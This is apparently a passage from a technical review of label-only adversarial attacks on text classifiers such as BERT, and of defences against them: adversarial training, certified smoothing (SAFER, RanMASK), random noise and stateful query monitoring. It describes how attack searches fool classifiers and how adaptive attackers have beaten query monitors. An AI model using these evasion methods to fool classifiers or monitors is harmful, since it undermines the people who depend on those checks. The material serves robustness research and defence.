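Averages can also hide strange individual texts. Guo and colleagues present one restaurant review as an example of LBA's superior similarity and fluency, but in it the attack changes "top notch" service to "top buttocks". They write that the attack also replaced "prompt" with "expeditious", which would be harmless. The printed example instead has "uneducated", which would turn a compliment into an insult.

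### What remains of the attacks

Spammers and abusive commenters often need readers only to get the point, so a clumsy altered text still works for them if it keeps its true label. But if the attack changes the true label, for example by turning a hostile review into a favourable one, the classifier's new answer is correct and the attacker has gained nothing.

Some successes also survive strict checks. Under the limits that Morris and colleagues set, TextFooler still fooled BERT on 10.6% of the MR snippets that BERT had classified correctly. In one of them, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's answer from negative to positive. The genetic algorithm's search did slightly better under the same limits, at 12.0%, but it took about 4,400 queries per snippet instead of 27.

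These texts were also harder to spot. Workers who saw a mixture of real and altered snippets classified them correctly 69.2% of the time for the original TextFooler and 58.8% for the strict version. Random guessing would give 50%.

A classifier that changes its answer when "film" becomes "films" is unreliable even when no one is attacking it, because ordinary writers choose between such words all the time. For testing reliability, a few hundred examples checked to confirm that their meaning is unchanged are more useful than a 95% success rate that includes texts whose meaning has changed.

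### Correcting a success rate

If people have checked a sample of successful texts, the correction is simple. With a success rate $S$ and a share $v$ of the successes that are valid,

$$S_{\text{valid}} = S \times v$$

HLBB's success rate against BERT on IMDB was 98.8%. If 96% of the altered reviews kept their label, counting only those as successes lowers the rate to 95%. On SNLI, the same calculation lowers the rate from 94% to 87%.

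This treats the judges as perfect. If they choose the original label for a share $a$ of unaltered texts and a share $b$ of invalid ones, their agreement on all the altered texts is $r = va + (1-v)b$, which gives

$$v = \frac{r - b}{a - b}$$

Studies report $r$ and occasionally $a$, but not $b$, which depends on how the invalid texts lost their original meaning. In a task with two labels, $b$ is about $1 - a$ if the invalid texts clearly have the opposite meaning, and about 0.5 if they are impossible to interpret, because the judge then has to guess.

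The table applies both assumptions to GPT-4o's judgments of texts that fooled BERT:

| Attack and collection | Reported success | Corrected, if invalid texts reverse their meaning | Corrected, if invalid texts are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBA, MR | 91% | 63% | 35% |
| HLBB, MR | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| LBA, Yelp | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| HLBB, Yelp | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| LBA, IMDB | 87% | 86% | 84% |
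| HLBB, IMDB | 87% | 55% | 22% |

On MR, both attacks have a reported success rate of 91%, but the correction removes between a third and three quarters of it. On Yelp, most of the reported rate remains. The correction therefore matters most for short reviews, which researchers also use most often to compare attacks.

The true rates for MR may be lower still. GPT-4o's 91.5% accuracy is for the original snippets in general, while the attacks target only those that BERT classified correctly, which are probably easier. A higher $a$ would lower the estimate of $v$.

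However, multiplying by $v$ underestimates what an attacker could achieve by checking validity during the search. When an attack stops at an invalid text, a valid one may exist a few replacements away. Morris and colleagues allowed for this by applying their limits at every step, though this also rejected some good replacements. A fairer estimate would come from using a more accurate check during the search, then having people label both the altered texts and the originals.

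## Defences when only the label is exposed

The operator of a classifier can defend against these attacks by removing errors, so that fewer altered texts get the wrong label, or by making the existing errors harder to find. A lower attack success rate doesn't show which of these a defence has done, because an attack fails both when no adversarial text exists within its limits and when its search misses one. A model that seems robust against one search method can therefore fail against another.

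### Is hiding the scores a defence?

Returning only the label doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so the same adversarial texts still exist, but finding one takes more queries. In the fairest comparison described earlier, LimeAttack succeeded about as often as TextFooler but needed 5 to 21 times as many queries.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed how much unhelpful scores alone can improve a test result. They divided the logits of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, by a very small temperature, which pushed its confidence close to 100% without changing any label. With a temperature of 0.01, the toy classifier's logits for the original review and the version with "startlingly" would be 160 and 30. Both probabilities would round to 1.0000, but replacing "funny" as well would still turn the review "negative".

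The table gives DeBERTa's after-attack accuracy on MR snippets:

| Attack | Original scores | Overconfident scores | Scores rescaled by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

To get the last column, Raina and colleagues found the temperature at which the scores best fitted a set of labeled texts. They ran each attack on the rescaled scores, then tested the resulting texts on the unmodified model. Almost all the apparent robustness disappeared.

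An attacker who sees only labels has no scores to rescale. But the original and overconfident models return the same labels, so a label-only attack would work equally well against both. Label-only attacks are therefore a useful check on defences that researchers have tested only against score-based attacks.

Hiding scores also prevents paying customers from choosing their own threshold or sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer. A company that runs its own classifier does not have this problem, since it still sees the scores.

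### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove errors by teaching the classifier with altered texts. In its ideal form, it looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(x', y; \theta)\right]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of allowed alterations of $x$, $y$ is the true label and $L$ is the loss. Finding the worst alteration of every text at every training step would take too long. The usual shortcut is to attack some training texts once, add the results to the training set with their original labels, and train again.

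Maheshwary and colleagues retrained BERT with adversarial examples that HLBB generated from 10% of the IMDB and SNLI training texts. When they attacked the retrained model, after-attack accuracy was 15% higher and the share of words changed was 10% higher. These are probably percentage points, since after-attack accuracy had been only 1.1% on IMDB and 5.2% on SNLI. If so, the retrained model still misclassified most of the attacked texts.

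The method also depends on adversarial examples that still fit their original labels. If an attack has turned a favourable review into a hostile one, training on the altered review with the old label teaches the classifier to label hostile text as favourable.

Liu and colleagues tested HQA-Attack on AG's News against BERT models hardened in three ways. The first model was trained on examples from HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. The second used SHIELD, which combines several "expert" output layers using random weights. The third used DNE, which trains on random mixtures of the vectors of a word and its synonyms.

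| Defence | After-attack accuracy | Similarity | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.8% | 0.74 | 11.0% |
| HotFlip | 21.7% | 0.73 | 10.2% |
| SHIELD | 12.6% | 0.76 | 10.1% |
| DNE | 18.6% | 0.75 | 9.8% |

All three defences helped, but even the best left nearly four texts in five misclassified. HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, which share HQA-Attack's random start, produced the same accuracies. These accuracies therefore measure resistance to large numbers of random synonym replacements, and could be higher under a strict limit on changes. On the texts that the defences failed to protect, HQA-Attack needed no more replacements than it did without them.

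Some kinds of defensive training also lower accuracy on ordinary texts. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared several on AG's News in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. ASCC, which trains on mixtures of synonym vectors, lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts from 95.1% to 90.1% and raised its accuracy under TextFooler only from 36.8% to 41.2%. FreeLB, which trains on small changes to the word vectors, kept ordinary accuracy at 95.1% and raised accuracy under TextFooler to 49.9%.

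Some gains from training may come from distorted scores. One method that Raina and colleagues tested made DeBERTa overconfident by accident. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5%, but fell to 18.4% when they rescaled the scores, almost the same as for ordinary training. Training at a high temperature, which pushes the logits of different labels further apart, gave a smaller gain that remained after rescaling. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered snippets by one percentage point.

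### Certificates for synonym replacement

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a defined set can change the label a classifier gives to a particular text. It holds however many queries the attacker makes and whatever the attacker can see, because it rules out successful alterations within that set rather than making them harder to find.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, obtained certificates by randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote:

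1. Give every word a set of up to 100 related words, including itself.
2. Make many copies of the text, replacing each word with a random member of its set.
3. Classify every copy and return the most common label.

If an attacker replaces "honest" with "frank", the copies draw from the set for "frank" instead. But if the two sets share most of their members, the vote can't change much. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the set for word $i$ and the set for any of its synonyms, as a share of the set's size. If the attacker may replace every word, the vote share of any label can change by at most

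$$Q = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The winning label is certain to survive if it leads the runner-up by more than $2Q$.

Suppose the overlap is 0.95 for each of the toy review's three weighted words, and the other words have no synonyms. Then $Q = 1 - 0.95^3$, or about 0.14. If 80% of the copies are "positive", no replacement can reduce that share below 66%, so the label is certified. If only 60% are "positive", the share could fall to 46%, so the label is not certified.

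With 20 such words, $Q$ would be 0.64 and a certificate would be impossible. SAFER avoids this by building its sets from chains of synonyms. Unless a chain leads to more than 100 words, the words it links all have the same set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote.

Larger word sets make certificates easier to obtain, until the random copies become too garbled to classify. With a convolutional network on IMDB, raising the maximum set size from 20 to 100 words increased certified accuracy (the share of texts with both a correct label and a certificate) from 65.6% to 81.2%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed. At 1,000 words, both accuracies fell below 68%.

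BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, while TextFooler lowered an ordinary BERT model's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Results vary greatly between datasets. On Amazon reviews, a convolutional network's certified accuracy was only 24.9%.

The proof covers only replacements in the defender's chosen synonym table, which in these tests paired words whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. HLBB draws on a word's 50 nearest neighbours, and some of these will fall outside the table. The defender could use a larger table, but the random copies would then need to vary more, which lowers accuracy.

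A larger table would also contain more bad synonyms. If it listed "just" as a synonym for "hardly", a certified classifier would have to give "hardly memorable" and "just memorable" the same label, even though readers might label them differently.

### Certificates for any replacement

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which removed the need for a synonym table. RanMASK hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. If it hides most of the text, a few altered words will be missing from many of the copies. The certificate therefore covers any replacement words, including misspellings, up to a limit on how many words change.

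Take a text of $h$ words of which each copy keeps $k$, and an attacker who alters $d$ words. The probability that a copy contains at least one altered word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

If a share $p$ of the copies of the original text get the correct label, that label is safe as long as

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

where $\beta$ is the share of correct labels among those copies of the original that keep at least one of the $d$ positions. Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to $p$.

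An average AG's News item has 43 words, and hiding 90% of them leaves four. If $p$ is 0.90 and the attacker alters five words, $\Delta$ is 0.40 and the left side is 0.54, so the label is safe. If the attacker alters six, the left side falls to 0.48 and the certificate fails.

Setting $\beta$ equal to $p$ is optimistic. Zeng and colleagues checked it by choosing positions at random, but an attacker would choose the words that matter most. In the earlier random-masking example, the toy review stayed "positive" in 62.5% of all masked versions, but it stayed "positive" in every version that kept "refreshingly". $\beta$ is therefore 1 for an attacker who replaces that word. Using that value shrinks the guarantee for the news item from five words to four.

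More masking gives stronger certificates but lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. These are the results for RoBERTa on AG's News. At least half of the texts have a certificate for the number of words in the last column:

| Words hidden | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Altered words covered |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 |

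HQA-Attack changes about five words in an average news item, so these certificates are large enough to be useful. Sentiment classifiers are harder to protect because sentiment often depends on one or two words, which heavy masking hides. On SST-2, certifying predictions against two altered words required masking 70% of the text, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92.4% to 83.3%.

### What the vote hides

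Voting also changes the scores that an attacker sees. Nearly all the copies usually agree, so a score based on the vote barely moves when one word changes. Zeng and colleagues compared this with averaging the logits of the copies, which gives a more gradual score. These are BERT's accuracies on AG's News under TextFooler:

| Defence | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
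| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 68.6% | 13.2% |

Without a defence, accuracy under attack was 5.6%. Hiding 5% of the words gives almost no certified protection, yet it seemed to work better than hiding 90% when the predictions on masked copies were combined by vote. Most of that result, and of SAFER's, came from disrupting TextFooler. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about random masking, which did best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew.

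A label-only attacker doesn't use the scores, so the 78.6% may overstate SAFER's robustness to such an attack. The certificates still apply because they don't depend on how the attacker searches.

Voting is also slow. Hoang and colleagues found that BERT took 75 seconds on the IMDB test set without a defence, 1,752 seconds with RanMASK and 1,772 with SAFER. The delay affects all users, most of whom aren't attackers.

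### Random variation in the answers

Hoang and colleagues propose AdvFooler, a defence that needs less computation. It adds random noise to the vectors passed between a network's layers and requires no retraining. The same IMDB test took 77 seconds with AdvFooler. In their main experiments, they chose the amount of noise so that accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most one percentage point.

Noise disrupts the reversed search that many label-only attacks use. As the attack restores original words, it approaches the decision boundary, where noise can easily change the label. A single misleading label can make the attack restore one word too many, and the classifier then usually labels the final text correctly.

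Hoang and colleagues tested a noise-based defence against a label-only attack of the HLBB type, apparently on AG's News. They submitted each final text five times and took the most common label as the prediction. The defence raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. But the attack was unusually weak even without the defence. In the original HLBB paper, HLBB reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 5.8%.

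They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, and they acknowledge that averaging over repeated queries would recover roughly the original signal. Random variation therefore multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs but removes few of the classifier's errors. It also means that an ordinary user's comment may pass one day and the same comment fail another, which is hard to justify when someone appeals.

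### Limiting and monitoring queries

A strict limit on submissions can make a search impractical. If a shop accepted 20 reviews a day from each account, an attack that needed 50 queries would take three days, and one that needed 1,000 would take 50. Few shoppers would notice such a limit, but a business that classifies thousands of texts a day could not work under it. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts.

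Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting attacks from the pattern of queries instead of their number. The service stores past inputs and compares each new one with them. A run of near-identical inputs suggests that someone is searching for an adversarial example.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that stores a short fingerprint of every query, made from overlapping stretches of the input, and flags a new query if more than half of its fingerprint matches an earlier one. On four image datasets, it detected all five of the attacks tested, usually within seven queries. The Boundary Attack took the longest to detect, at 19 to 48 queries. When the system rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

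Text seems well suited to the same idea. A 20-word review contains 16 overlapping five-word runs, and replacing one word in the middle leaves 11 of them intact. A random starting text may look quite different from the original, but most later queries differ from the previous one by only a word or two.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem with text than with images, because people resubmit a comment after correcting a typing error, and many customers write nearly the same short review. *Blacklight* reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but this was measured on collections of separate photographs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera.

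The defender also has to decide whose queries to compare. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), some systems keep a separate history for each account, which fails if the attacker opens several accounts. Blacklight avoids this by comparing queries from all accounts, but one person's text can then trigger an alarm because it resembles a stranger's. The paper also reports that attackers who adapt their queries have beaten such systems, including Blacklight.

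Monitoring for similar texts would also miss an attacker who trains a surrogate on ordinary, varied reviews and submits only the finished text. A limit on the number of queries would hinder that attacker more.

Unlike a label-only attacker, the defender can see the model's scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a method that flags accounts whose inputs often fall near the decision boundary, where the top two labels have almost equal probabilities. HLBB and its successors submit inputs near this boundary by design. The original toy review has a 0.83 probability of being "positive", while HLBB's final version, "a pleasantly honest and comical film", has 0.45. A single borderline review isn't evidence of an attack, but dozens from the same account would be suspicious.

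### Defending language models

The tests on text described so far used BERT and similar models, and Raina and colleagues leave larger generative models to future work. *RobustMask* (2025) continues the research on masking but applies it to document-ranking systems, not to language models used as classifiers.

In the temperature test by Formento and colleagues, described earlier, more random answers made the label-only SSPAttack less successful, much as Hoang and colleagues' results would suggest, but made CEAttack, which uses the model's stated confidence, more successful. Random answers may therefore protect a language model only if attackers can't also ask it how sure it is. A company can prevent this by fixing the prompt and returning only the label, as in the earlier shop example.

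Smoothing can be used with a closed model because it needs only the labels the model returns. A customer could send 100 altered copies of each text and use the most common label, but would pay for 100 calls instead of one. SAFER and RanMASK also train their classifiers on altered copies. Customers of a closed model often can't do this, so accuracy on ordinary texts might fall further than it did for BERT.
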